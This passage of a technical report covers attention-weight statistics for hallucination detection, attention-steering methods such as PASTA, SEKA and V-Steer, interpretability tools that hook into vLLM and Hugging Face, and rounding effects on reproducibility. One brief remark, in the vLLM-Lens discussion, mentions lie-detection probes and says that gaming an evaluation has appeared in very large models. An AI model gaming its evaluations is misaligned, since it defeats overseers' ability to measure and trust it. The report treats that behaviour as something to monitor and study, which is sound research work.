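The statistics were also more accurate than those from materialised weights. Volodichev and colleagues compared both with a 64-bit calculation, using random inputs and real activations from Qwen3-8B. The table gives the average absolute error in the least accurate setting.

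| Statistic | Materialised weights | Modified kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.016 | 0.0000035 |
| Largest weight | 0.0043 | 0.00000015 |
| Effective support | 5.3 | 0.0059 |

Effective support is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is roughly the number of tokens that share the attention. An error of 5.3 is large, since typical values were around 12. The difference arises because the dense method rounds every weight to 16 bits before adding them up, while the modified kernels add 32-bit numbers and never write out the individual weights. The errors matter less for comparing heads, because even the dense method ranked them almost exactly as the 64-bit calculation did.

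The software can't yet calculate these statistics token by token during generation and needs the finished answer, although a different kernel could in principle keep the running totals as the model generates text. It also doesn't support sliding windows or score capping, so it runs layers that use either one but collects no statistics from them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, that would exclude the half of the layers that have a 128-token window.

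### Whether attention statistics improve detection

To find out whether the statistics are useful, Volodichev and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a text, a question and an existing answer. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to predict whether the text supported the answer. The classifier could already use hidden states (residual-stream vectors) from one middle layer, which take almost no extra computation to read, so attention statistics are worth collecting only if they improve the predictions.

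They tried two sets of attention features. One has seven features from the fused and lookup methods, taken from heads that tend to copy earlier text. The other takes the attention values of the most-attended tokens in every head and compresses them to 64 numbers, which requires the more compute-intensive rescoring. The table shows results for two of the four model sizes. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations that the classifier detects, and 1 is a perfect score.

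| Test set and model | Hidden states only | With seven cheap features | With features from every head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth QA, 0.6B | 0.557 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| RAGTruth QA, 4B | 0.566 | 0.547 | 0.566 |
| HaluBench, 0.6B | 0.697 | 0.698 | 0.724 |
| HaluBench, 4B | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| TRIVIA+, 0.6B | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.636 |
| TRIVIA+, 4B | 0.634 | 0.639 | 0.674 |

Volodichev and colleagues report that attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations of test set and model, and never significantly reduced it. In two of the six, the improvement was significant only over a classifier using the model's output probabilities. In the other four (the smallest and largest models on RAGTruth QA, and the two largest on HaluBench), one of the two attention sets significantly improved on hidden states. The test sets were small, so the tests may have missed some modest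 improvements. When the classifier had both hidden states and output probabilities, adding the seven low-compute features gave no significant improvement in any combination.

The larger attention set also draws on every layer of the model, while the hidden states come from only one. Hidden states from several layers might close some of the gap, so comparing the two across the same layers would be a fairer test of what attention adds.

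By themselves, the seven features that take little compute predicted hallucinations on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ about as well as a classifier that used only the words in the answer, not the supporting text. On RAGTruth QA, they did clearly better than that classifier. The set of attention features covering every head beat it on all three datasets.

These detectors are useful, but they don't explain how a hallucination arose. The Qwen3 models read answers that other models had written, so their attention can't reveal the mechanism that produced those answers. A classifier can also rely on a statistic that only correlates with errors. Volodichev and colleagues tested for this indirectly by choosing each detector's settings on one type of question and applying the detector to five others, including medical research, finance and reading comprehension.

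A simplified version of Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer, fell to an average AUC of 0.51 on new types of question, about chance. Two other published detectors lost no more than 0.01 AUC on average, but one of them, INTRYGUE, scored only 0.38 to 0.41 on a reading-comprehension set, which is worse than chance. No attention-based detector scored above 0.53 on questions about financial filings.

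## Changing attention through a kernel's inputs

Editing a recomputed or exported attention weight changes nothing in the model, so a researcher who wants to change what a head attends to must change the fused kernel's inputs, change its code, or overwrite the head's output afterwards. These methods differ in which attention patterns they can produce and in the resources they require. The examples below reuse the earlier row with scores 2, 1, 3 and 0, weights 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032, values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and an output of 24.71.

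### Masks

A mask sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax. This removes the link and raises the remaining weights, as in attention knockout. Masking the third token gives an output of 15.15, whereas setting its weight to zero after the softmax would give 5.39.

A researcher can get the second result from an unmodified kernel by setting the third token's value vector to zero. But that removes the token's content for every later query, while a mask can stop a single query in a single head from attending to that token.

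Regular masks take little memory. *FlashBias* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that skip fully masked blocks, or that store only where each masked stretch starts and ends. An irregular mask may need an entry for every pair of tokens.

### Adding a bias to the scores

Adding a number to each score before the softmax can produce any pattern of positive weights that sum to one. If the current weights are $a_{ij}$ and the desired ones are $a'_{ij}$, the required bias is

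$$b_{ij} = \log \frac{a'_{ij}}{a_{ij}}, \qquad \text{because} \qquad e^{s_{ij} + b_{ij}} = e^{s_{ij}}\,\frac{a'_{ij}}{a_{ij}} = e^{\text{LSE}_i}\, a'_{ij}$$

The desired weights sum to one, so the new softmax denominator is still $e^{\text{LSE}_i}$, and dividing by it leaves $a'_{ij}$. For example, biases of 0, 2, −2 and 0 swap the second and third weights, and the output becomes 19.14. In an ordinary softmax, $\log a'_{ij} - s_{ij}$ works equally well without the LSE, since it differs only by a constant across the row.

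The same algebra turns some edits after the softmax into edits before it. Halving a weight and renormalising the row is equivalent to adding log 0.5 (about −0.69) to its score. In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) scale down attention to tokens whose information has probably already arrived through other tokens. They use the identity above to argue that a fused kernel could run their method, but they ran all their experiments with the full attention table, so the speed of a fused version is unknown.

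A bias can't produce negative weights, and a weight of exactly zero requires a mask. Memory is the larger problem, because a separate bias for every pair of tokens in each of 32 heads takes 65.5 GB per layer at 32,000 tokens, as much as the table of weights that the fused kernel avoids writing.

### Biases that need little memory

Many useful biases have a simple structure that takes much less space. Suppose the bias is a dot product of two short vectors, $b_{ij} = f_i \cdot g_j$, each with $R$ numbers. Wu and colleagues append these numbers to the queries and keys:

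$$\frac{[\,q_i \mid \sqrt{d}\, f_i\,] \cdot [\,k_j \mid g_j\,]}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + f_i \cdot g_j$$

An unmodified kernel then computes the biased scores. The scaling factor must stay at $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the original key length, because a kernel that calculates it from the longer vectors would shrink every score.

Wu and colleagues built this method for models with built-in attention biases such as ALiBi, which needs two extra numbers per token. The method also suits interventions, such as raising the attention scores of a chosen set of tokens by the same amount for every query. This takes one extra number per query and key. At 32,000 tokens, that is 64,000 numbers per head, compared with about a billion for a full table of biases.

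Rewriting the whole pattern of one query also takes only one extra number. The researcher sets $f$ to 1 for that query and 0 for all the others, and puts the biases in $g$. In the swap above, $g$ is 0, 2, −2 and 0. Rewriting the patterns of ten queries takes at most ten extra numbers, but rewriting every query's pattern in a long text could take as many numbers per token as there are tokens, which saves nothing. In every case, the researcher has to edit the code that calls the kernel, because the code after the projections expects vectors of a fixed length.

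### Functions inside the kernel

FlexAttention, a PyTorch interface, lets users change attention scores inside the kernel. The user writes a function that takes a score, its head, and the positions of its query and key, and returns a new score. The compiler inserts this function just before the softmax. In one of PyTorch's examples, the function doubles every score between tokens at most eight positions apart. The function can also read numbers from main memory, so a user can boost marked tokens in one head by supplying a list with one entry per token.

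You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flashlight*, write the general form as

$$\text{softmax}\big(f(QK^\top / \sqrt{d})\big)\,V$$

where $f$ changes each score separately. The function can't use the LSE, the current weight or anything else that depends on the rest of the row. Doubling a token's weight and renormalising fits this form, because it only adds log 2 to the score. Setting the weight to 0.3 doesn't, because the required bias depends on the competing scores. The researcher would have to calculate that bias in an earlier pass and supply it as data.

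Changes after the softmax don't fit either. You et al. give the example of differential attention, which subtracts one attention result from another. Boychev, Petrov and Dimitrov (2026), in *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels*, add that a function limited to one pair at a time can't reuse work across neighbouring pairs. This limits the function's speed but doesn't restrict the edits it can make.

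PyTorch reports that the older version of FlexAttention reaches roughly 60 per cent of FlashAttention-3's throughput on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The version built on FlashAttention-4 is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the older one when computation is the bottleneck. However, the newer version compiles any plain number in the function into the kernel, so trying ten steering strengths can require compiling the kernel ten times.

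A bias can also recover gradients that a fused kernel discards. The gradient with respect to a bias equals the gradient with respect to the score it is added to, so using a table of zeros as the bias exposes the score gradients without changing the model. FlexAttention's older version can return these gradients, though it needs memory for the full table. Its FlashAttention-4 version can't return them yet.

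### Editing queries and keys

A hook on the query or key projection can change attention with very little computation and without modifying the kernel or the code that calls it. But it is hard to change one score without changing others. Editing a key changes its score with every later query, and where several query heads share keys, the edit affects all of them. Editing a query changes its scores with every visible token.

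For a single query $q$, a researcher can raise a token's score by exactly $b$ by adding $b\sqrt{d}\,q / |q|^2$ to its key. If $b = 2$ and $q = (2, 0)$, the same edit changes the score for another query $q' = (-1, 1)$ by $2 \times (q' \cdot q)/|q|^2 = -1$, so the second query attends less to the token that the edit was meant to promote. With 128-dimensional keys, a researcher can choose the score changes independently for at most 128 queries. The calculation uses the vectors after position encoding, so a hook on the projection has to account for the rotation.

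Some models also normalise the length of each head's queries and keys. Lengthening a key before normalisation has no effect, and lengthening it afterwards gives the model a key outside its usual range. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) therefore adds a bias after the dot product, and caps it because too large a boost makes a model focus on the instruction at the expense of everything else. A bias of 4 multiplies the odds of attending to a token by about 55, which would raise an attention weight of 0.10 to 0.86.

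### Replacing the head output

The most general method is to let the kernel run normally and then overwrite its result. The researcher computes the head output for the desired attention weights and substitutes it using a hook at the input of the output projection. The weights can be zero or negative, and they needn't sum to one.

This is manageable for a few query tokens, but changing every row means doing the attention calculation a second time. Simple edits need less work. Without learned sinks, masking one token changes the output to

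$$z' = \frac{z - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j}$$

In the example, this means subtracting the third token's 19.32 from 24.71 and dividing by 0.356, which gives the mask's 15.15 apart from rounding. The researcher needs only one weight and one value vector, but finding that weight requires the row's LSE.

### Steering by reweighting

Attention steering uses these routes to make a model rely more on text that a user has marked. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which edits the attention weights after the softmax. PASTA first steers each head separately on several small training sets and keeps the heads that rank near the top on all of them. It increases the marked tokens' weights relative to the others in those heads and renormalises each row.

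PASTA as written can't use a fused kernel because it needs the table of attention weights. But its edit is equivalent to adding a bias to the attention scores. For example, making marked tokens ten times heavier relative to the rest is the same as adding 2.30 to their scores, which takes one extra number in each query and key vector. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of bias, adding a fixed amount to the instruction tokens' scores in every head.

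*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) instead chooses the bias separately for each query. If the marked text receives less than a target share of attention, the method adds the logarithm of the ratio of the target share to the current share. A fused kernel can measure the current share without a full table by making an extra pass with ones and zeros in place of the values, as described earlier.

This rule's formula falls short of the target share, although *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* describes it as enforcing a minimum. With a current share of 10 per cent and a target of 30, the formula triples the marked tokens' weights. Those weights then total 0.3 and the rest total 0.9, so the marked tokens get 25 per cent after renormalising. Reaching 30 per cent would take a bias of 1.35 instead of 1.10.

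### Steering by editing keys

SEKA, which Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edits the marked tokens' keys so that the model can keep using FlashAttention. To find a direction for the edit, Li and colleagues put either a relevant or an irrelevant question before the same sentence and recorded the keys of the words that answer the relevant one. For each key-value head in each layer, an SVD (the matrix decomposition described earlier) gives directions associated with relevance. SEKA enlarges the part of each marked key that lies along them:

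$$k'_j = k_j + g P k_j$$

Here $P$ projects onto the chosen directions and $g$ sets the strength. The full method combines two such terms. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough between the two kinds of question. A variant, AdaSEKA, combines several sets of directions according to the prompt's last query.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns the directions from the difference between relevant and irrelevant cases, which removes directions common to both. It also gives each head its own strength instead of switching it on or off.

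The table compares these methods on Qwen3-8B. CounterFact prompts state an old fact and then a marked new one, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model favours the new fact. Bias in Bios prompts give a biography with the relevant part marked and ask for the person's occupation.

| Method | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.0 | 76.1 | – | – |
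| PASTA | 92.7 | 86.3 | 187% | 23.12 GB |
| SEKA | 99.1 | 88.7 | 5% | 0.03 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 99.0 | 88.5 | 49% | 15.59 GB |
| PRISM-Δ | 99.2 | 89.6 | 26% | 0.02 GB |

Li and colleagues measured the overhead of PASTA, SEKA and AdaSEKA on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, using ten prompts at a time for the memory measurements. Ge and colleagues timed PRISM-Δ separately on a different GPU. AdaSEKA works with a fused kernel but still used a lot of memory with ten prompts at a time. With one prompt at a time, it added only 1.51 GB.

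Key editing doesn't always give the best accuracy. On Bias in Bios, PASTA scored 94.7 per cent with Gemma3-12B, compared with 93.0 for SEKA, and putting asterisks around the marked text scored 90.9 per cent with Qwen3-14B, compared with 90.3 for SEKA.

It is also unclear how much the learned directions matter. With random directions in the same heads, SEKA still scored 96.1 on CounterFact with Qwen3-8B. A random projection enlarges the whole key somewhat, which may be enough to attract attention. But on Gemma3-12B, random directions scored only 63.1, against 98.9 for the learned ones, so this explanation can't hold for every model.

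SEKA's edit has the same effect as adding $g\,(q_i \cdot P k_j)/\sqrt{d}$ to each attention score, and this term can be positive for one query and negative for another. Ge and colleagues needed a negative strength for Gemma3-12B on a pronoun-rewriting task, and they note that SEKA's published settings show the same pattern. Better accuracy alone therefore does not show that attention to the marked text rose. A researcher can check this by recomputing the attention weights from the edited keys.

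Steering can also make the text less fluent. On Bias in Bios with Qwen3-4B, SEKA lowered a fluency score from 4.64 to 3.68, and PRISM-Δ lowered it to 4.13. Editing only the values left fluency almost unchanged at 4.67, but raised accuracy only from 79.8 to 82.4 per cent, while editing only the keys raised it to 92.4 per cent.

### Steering by editing values

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee et al., 2026) describes V-Steer, a method that changes only values. It is for prompts in which the user's instruction conflicts with the system's, such as when the user's is "answer in French" and the system's is "answer in English". After the model reads the prompt, V-Steer finds the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the first predicted token than the system's does. In those heads, it multiplies the cached values of the system's instruction by 3.5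 and those of the user's by 0.25.

Multiplying a value has the same effect on the head output as multiplying its weight without renormalising. If the first token in the worked example belonged to the system's instruction and the third to the user's, the effective weights would be 0.829, 0.087, 0.161 and 0.032, which sum to 1.11. V-Steer still needs the attention weights to choose its heads, but only once and only for the prompt's last token.

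With V-Steer, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction in 83.5 per cent of simple conflicts, up from 6.8 per cent. Generating a token took 10.4 milliseconds with V-Steer, 10.3 without steering and 24.7 with attention reweighting. Zeng, Lee and colleagues attribute reweighting's slowdown to the attention table, and write that any attention steering must materialise it. The version they timed does, but they also show that reweighting is equivalent to a bias, which a fused kernel can apply without materialising the table.

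A simpler version of V-Steer boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 66.1 to 57.6. Multiplying the user message's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the loss to 1.9 points, but the model then followed the system's instruction in only 60.6 per cent of conflicts.

V-Steer's success doesn't show that the model originally failed because it attended to the wrong instruction. The edit leaves the prompt's queries and keys unchanged and makes one instruction's content count for more. This could change the answer regardless of what caused the failure.

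## What current tools expose, and whether they run the deployed model

A researcher can edit a key, a value or a residual-stream vector only with software that can access it while the model runs. Several libraries provide this access for models with downloadable weights. They differ in which activations they expose and in whether they run the same code as the engines that serve models to users.

### What each tool can read and write

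TransformerLens, an early and widely used library, reimplements each architecture in its own code, with hooks at nearly every step. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) contrasts this with wrapping the original Hugging Face code, which keeps the model's exact behaviour but leaves each architecture with its own names for the same parts.

nnsight takes the wrapping approach. The user writes ordinary Python statements that read or change internal values, and the library runs them in step with the model. Its source tracing also goes inside a module's `forward` function and exposes the results of individual operations. If that function computes attention with one call to a fused kernel, source tracing reaches the call's inputs and its result, but nothing in between.

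The nnterp library is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. To provide attention weights, it switches the model to eager attention and looks up the variable that holds them. Dumas warns that this can break when Hugging Face renames the variable.

Other tools start from a serving engine. vLLM has a built-in feature for saving hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* explains that it was built to train draft models, which are small models that propose tokens for a large one to check. vLLM could already pass hidden states to a draft model, so the feature adds a dummy draft model that stores them in its cache, and a second component writes them to disk. The feature saves hidden states only for the prompt's tokens, but a researcher can get them for an answer by feeding the finished answer back in as part of a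 prompt.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced DMI, which inserts copying steps into the model's code. vLLM-Lens, from the UK AI Security Institute, reads and steers the residual stream. The table also includes ORIGAMI and vLLM Hook, whose methods for obtaining attention weights appear earlier in this report.

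| Tool | Code it runs | Can read | Can write | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Its own reimplementation | Nearly every intermediate value | The same values | Yes |
| nnsight | Hugging Face, vLLM or any PyTorch model | Module inputs and outputs, operations inside a module's code, gradients | Module values and operations | Only with eager attention |
| nnterp | Hugging Face, through nnsight | Inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLPs | The same values | Only with eager attention, and not for every model |
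| vLLM's hidden-state extraction | vLLM | Hidden states of chosen layers, for prompt tokens | Nothing | No |
| DMI | Hugging Face or vLLM | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, head outputs, MLP values, logits | Nothing yet | Only with eager attention |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Residual stream | No |
| vLLM Hook | vLLM | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states | Recomputed from queries and keys |
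| ORIGAMI | vLLM with added kernels | Hidden states, values inside attention, router scores | The same values | Those above a threshold |

The "nothing yet" for DMI reflects the project page of DMI, which lists activation steering as future work.

The tools built on vLLM vary widely in how much they read. On Qwen3-4B, Project DMX counted 37 saved tensors per request with vLLM's own extraction and about 438 captures per forward pass with DMI, which amounts to roughly 13 times as much data per token. Neither total includes attention weights. Yu and colleagues demonstrated DMI by finding a duplicate-token head and an attention-sink head in Qwen3-0.6B. Although DMI is designed to leave fast serving undisturbed, they had to run the model with eager attention instead of the fast attention kernel to see where the heads attended.

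### Why compiled code and CUDA graphs bypass hooks

When a model generates one token at a time, many kernels finish so quickly that launching each one from Python takes much of the total time. Engines therefore use CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of kernel launches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that adding CUDA graphs made generation for a single request 1.26 times as fast.

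As Blum and colleagues explain, the engine records one graph for each of several fixed batch sizes, and each replay uses the same kernels, tensor shapes and memory addresses. A hook's Python code can run during recording. Any kernel it launches becomes part of the graph and runs on every replay, but its other actions, such as adding a tensor to a list or checking a condition, happen only during recording.

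Suppose a hook adds a steering vector multiplied by a strength of 4. The recorded kernel adds it on every replay. If the researcher later changes the strength to 8 in Python, replays still use 4 because that number is fixed in the recording. To make the strength adjustable, the tool has to store it at a fixed address in GPU memory and have the kernel read it on each replay. ORIGAMI uses a buffer like this to decide which interventions apply to which user's request.

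Compilation causes a related problem because it can merge steps from several modules into one kernel. A hook between those steps can force the compiled program to stop and return to Python, and a hook added after compilation may never run.

The simplest solution is to turn off both optimisations and let Python launch the kernels one by one. vLLM calls this eager mode, which is easy to confuse with eager attention, but the attention kernel can still be fused in eager mode. Hooks at module boundaries work again, but they still can't read the attention weights.

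Yu and colleagues measured how much time a tool loses by leaving the optimised path. On Qwen3-1.7B, DMI increased prompt-reading time by 1.36 per cent and generation-step time by 5.05 per cent. When they replaced its recorded copying steps with Python callbacks, these figures rose to 21.63 and 63.67 per cent, and nearly all the extra time came from slower computation. Ordinary PyTorch hooks more than doubled both times, partly because the model also had to wait while the hooks copied data off the GPU.

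### Speed comparisons

Every published comparison here comes from the developers of one of the tools in it.

| Who ran the test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens developers | Save one layer's residual stream for 1,000 answers from OPT-30B | 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight on vLLM, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens |
| Blum and colleagues (ORIGAMI) | Steer one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Time between tokens rose 1.2% with ORIGAMI, 154% with nnsight, 443% with TransformerLens |
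| Yu and colleagues (DMI) | Read seven values per layer from three models in Hugging Face | Running time rose 0.4–6.8% with DMI, 34–60% with PyTorch hooks, 54–71% with nnsight |
| Ko and Chen (vLLM Hook) | Steer Phi-3-mini | 2.71 seconds with vLLM Hook, 25.12 with Hugging Face, 2.67 in vLLM without steering |

Much of the difference comes from the engine each tool runs on. Blum and colleagues compared nnsight and TransformerLens with unmodified vLLM, so their percentages include the gap between a serving engine and slower research code. Yu and colleagues ran every tool they tested on Hugging Face and found much less overhead for nnsight. The engine also explains the vLLM-Lens result, since Hugging Face was already about eight times slower on that task.

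These results also go out of date quickly. The vLLM-Lens developers tested version 0.6.3 of nnsight. In a provisional test of a later fix, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers also ran their tests on the cluster they had optimised vLLM-Lens for. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, but they tested version 0, which prevented CUDA graph replay.

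ORIGAMI's closest competitor was EasySteer, a steering tool for vLLM. EasySteer's simplest mode also runs inside the CUDA graph, and in that mode the two tools had similar overhead. For more complex interventions, EasySteer had to split the graph and return to Python between the pieces, which cut throughput by up to 39 per cent.

A tool's speed limits which models researchers can study. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. Its developers argue that studying models this large matters because some behaviours, such as gaming an evaluation, have appeared in very large models but not in smaller ones.

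### How many methods need attention weights

A tool that reaches only the residual stream may be enough if most methods need nothing else. The survey of 20 methods by Blum and colleagues assigns each paper to one of ten representative methods, which gives these totals:

| Where the method acts | Methods | Number that only read |
|---|---|---|
| After the MLP block | 12 | 3 |
| After the MLP or attention block | 1 | 0 |
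| On values inside the attention block | 1 | 0 |
| On the router of a mixture-of-experts layer | 2 | 0 |
| On attention weights | 4 | 4 |

Thirteen of the 20 can therefore work with block outputs, and only four need attention weights. Three of those four detect hallucinations, and the fourth studies jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

However, the survey's sample favours block outputs. Blum and colleagues were designing a system for running interpretability methods on live traffic, so they chose mostly probes, detectors and steering methods. They left out work like the indirect object identification study, which had to patch the inputs of individual heads and compare their attention before and after. The survey is therefore good evidence about what a monitoring system needs, but weaker evidence about what it takes to explain a mechanism.

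In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Ko and Chen survey more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026. They give vLLM's built-in hidden-state extraction a "programmability" of 12.23 per cent and their own tool, vLLM Hook, 100 per cent, but the slides do not define the term.

If the 12.23 per cent figure is the share of methods that a tool can run, the two surveys roughly agree. vLLM's extraction can read hidden states but can't change them, and only three methods (15 per cent) in Blum and colleagues' survey read a block's output without writing anything back. On this interpretation, the shortfall arises mostly because vLLM can't change hidden states, and less because of attention weights.

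The score of 100 per cent is harder to accept. Version 1 of vLLM Hook, as Ko and colleagues describe it, comes with three components: one captures hidden states, one captures queries and keys, and one steers hidden states. Methods that act on a router need a different component. The slides list gradients with respect to internal states among the things that vLLM doesn't support, but they don't show that vLLM Hook supplies them. The score may count everything that a user could add to the tool.

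### When the residual stream is enough

The residual stream suits many probes and steering methods. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text or the model's behaviour from a hidden state, regardless of which head supplied the information. A steering method adds a vector to the stream, and every later block receives the change. Companies already use such methods in products. Blum and colleagues cite Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini and a system at Rakuten that finds personal information using features from a separate model running alongside the main one.

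The Rakuten example shows that a useful detector doesn't need to read the deployed model. To classify text, it can use any model that represents the relevant property. But a probe on a separate model can't show what the deployed model represents, and even a probe on the deployed model shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Residual-stream access also lets a researcher rebuild a layer's attention weights in a standard transformer by saving the vectors that enter the layer, as the robot controller described earlier does for one head. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of hidden states from Qwen3-8B take 268 MB for about 8,000 tokens, so one layer takes 67 MB. From those 67 MB, a researcher can rebuild the layer's full attention table, which takes about 4.3 GB, or just a few rows of it.

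In principle, the same approach works for edits. The researcher recalculates the layer with different attention weights, subtracts the original layer output from the new one, and adds the difference to the stream after that layer in a second run. Every later layer then receives the same input as if the attention itself had been edited. But the researcher has to run the whole layer, including its MLP, outside the engine, and repeat this for each generated token that the edit affects. If the edit changes keys or values, the engine's cache still holds the old ones, so later tokens need corrections too.

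Residual-only tools are therefore more an inconvenience than a limit on what a determined researcher could calculate. In practice, researchers use them to steer whole layers, and the limits on interpretation described earlier apply.

Even a residual-stream hook can give wrong results in vLLM, whose layers can return the stream as two parts that must be added together. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models inside vLLM, therefore edits the sum of the two parts. If one coordinate of the stream is 10, stored as 4 and 6, adding 3 to either part correctly gives 13, but doubling only the first part gives 14 instead of 20. A hook that edits only one part can thus work for additive steering but give the wrong result for scaling or patching.

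### Same parameters, different code

Moving a model into a research library can change it through software errors, even if the parameters are identical. Dumas says that reimplementations such as TransformerLens introduce numerical mismatches with the original models, but the paper doesn't measure them. Schmitt-Ulms similarly warns that when draft models are trained on hidden states from Hugging Face and then used in vLLM, small mismatches create "a whole class of potential bugs".

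Wrapping the original code avoids a second implementation, but changes to that code can affect experiments. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tensor instead of a tuple containing it. This caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments.

Such an error could go unnoticed. Suppose a hook adds a steering vector to the first item of a layer's output. In the old format, that item was the tensor of hidden states for every prompt in the batch, but in the new format it contains only the first prompt's hidden states. The addition still works because the shapes are compatible, but the hook now steers only the first prompt. In a batch of 32, the measured effect of steering could fall to about a thirty-second of its true size without any error message.

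nnterp runs several tests when it loads a model. It checks the shapes of module outputs and confirms that interventions change the result, and Dumas writes that these tests caught the Transformers change on the first day. It also checks that attention weights sum to one, a test that correct weights fail in models with learned sinks. One such model, gpt-oss, belongs to the four model families for which nnterp's support for attention weights is unfinished.

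Readers often can't tell which implementation a paper used. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Only about 36 per cent of those that released no code named the engine they used.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Two correct implementations can also disagree because computers round. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore return different results.

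The same model can give varying answers because the batch size changes. An engine processes many users' requests together, and a kernel may divide its sums differently for a batch of 2 than for a batch of 200, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines argues that a common explanation, that the GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for a forward pass, where the usual kernels give exactly the same result for the same batch.

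The deployed model doesn't have one exact set of activations for a prompt unless the inference engine uses kernels that keep the order of additions fixed for every batch size. Without such kernels, a research run can match the deployed model's activations only approximately, and so can another run on the same server.

Reading a value can also change how it is rounded. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. A fused kernel can keep an intermediate value in 32 bits, but a tool that saves the value may force the program to round it first. Near 1, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so 1.005 becomes 1.0078, and the model uses the rounded value in later steps. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Most of DMI's hooks left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on queries and keys changed it in bfloat16. Those hooks had no effect in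 32-bit arithmetic.

Blum and colleagues report that ORIGAMI generates the same tokens as unmodified vLLM when it only reads activations. This is good evidence that the tool runs almost the same model, although the activations could differ slightly without changing the tokens.

### How far the outputs diverge

A tiny rounding difference can change a whole answer. If the two most likely tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.99, a change of 0.02 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may have little in common with the original.

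Verma measured this in vLLM by changing only the attention backend, the set of kernels that computes attention. Between 39 and 55 per cent of prompts produced different text. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered the school mathematics questions in GSM8K with two fused backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer. The text differed for 55.1 per cent of questions, compared with 0.86 per cent between repeated runs on the same backend. Accuracy was 90.2 per cent with one backend and 92.6 per cent with the other. Accuracy changed far less than the text, so for most questions where the text differed, both answers must have been right or both wrong.

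Differences between whole engines can be larger. In a study that Verma cites, Pape and colleagues kept the weights, prompts and hardware fixed and found that GSM8K accuracy for one reasoning model varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Some of this variation came from the engines' default settings, which users can correct, so rounding doesn't account for all of it.

These results suggest that growing numerical differences can affect patching experiments that judge long answers. They make it more plausible that such differences, rather than transferred information, produced some of the passes in the earlier study of Qwen3's thinking mode. Experiments that measure logits after a single forward pass avoid this amplification, but rounding still limits their precision. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if a program stores its logits in that format, rounding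 may erase an effect of 0.05 on one logit or more than double it.

Gradients can be less reliable than outputs. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) ran several attention backends on eight saved sets of inputs and compared their gradients with a 64-bit calculation. PyTorch's fused backends had a median relative error of about 2.2 in the query gradient, meaning the error was more than twice as large as the true gradient. The unfused versions had median relative errors between 0.003 and 0.004.

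The formula given earlier for the gradients with respect to the scores suggests how this can happen. Those gradients sum to zero across a row when the head output is exact. In the running example, bfloat16 rounds the head output from 24.71 to 24.75, so with $g = 1$ the gradients sum to −0.04. When the kernel multiplies them by the keys to get the query gradient, this remainder multiplies any component that all the keys share. If that component is large, the error can exceed the real gradient.

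The paper investigates why gradients blow up late in training, so its eight cases are probably much worse than average. Still, attribution patching uses gradients like these to rank queries. The gradients may also differ between runs, because the usual FlashAttention backward pass adds numbers in whatever order the processors finish, as Thinking Machines notes. A researcher can check the gradients by recalculating them in 32-bit arithmetic.

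### Whether a different implementation changes the conclusion

No measurement so far shows that a researcher would have reached a different conclusion with another backend. The clearest case comes from *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a study of cache compression, which saves memory by deleting some of a model's stored keys and values. The study compared six published methods with three simple rules, such as keeping only the start of the text and the most recent tokens.

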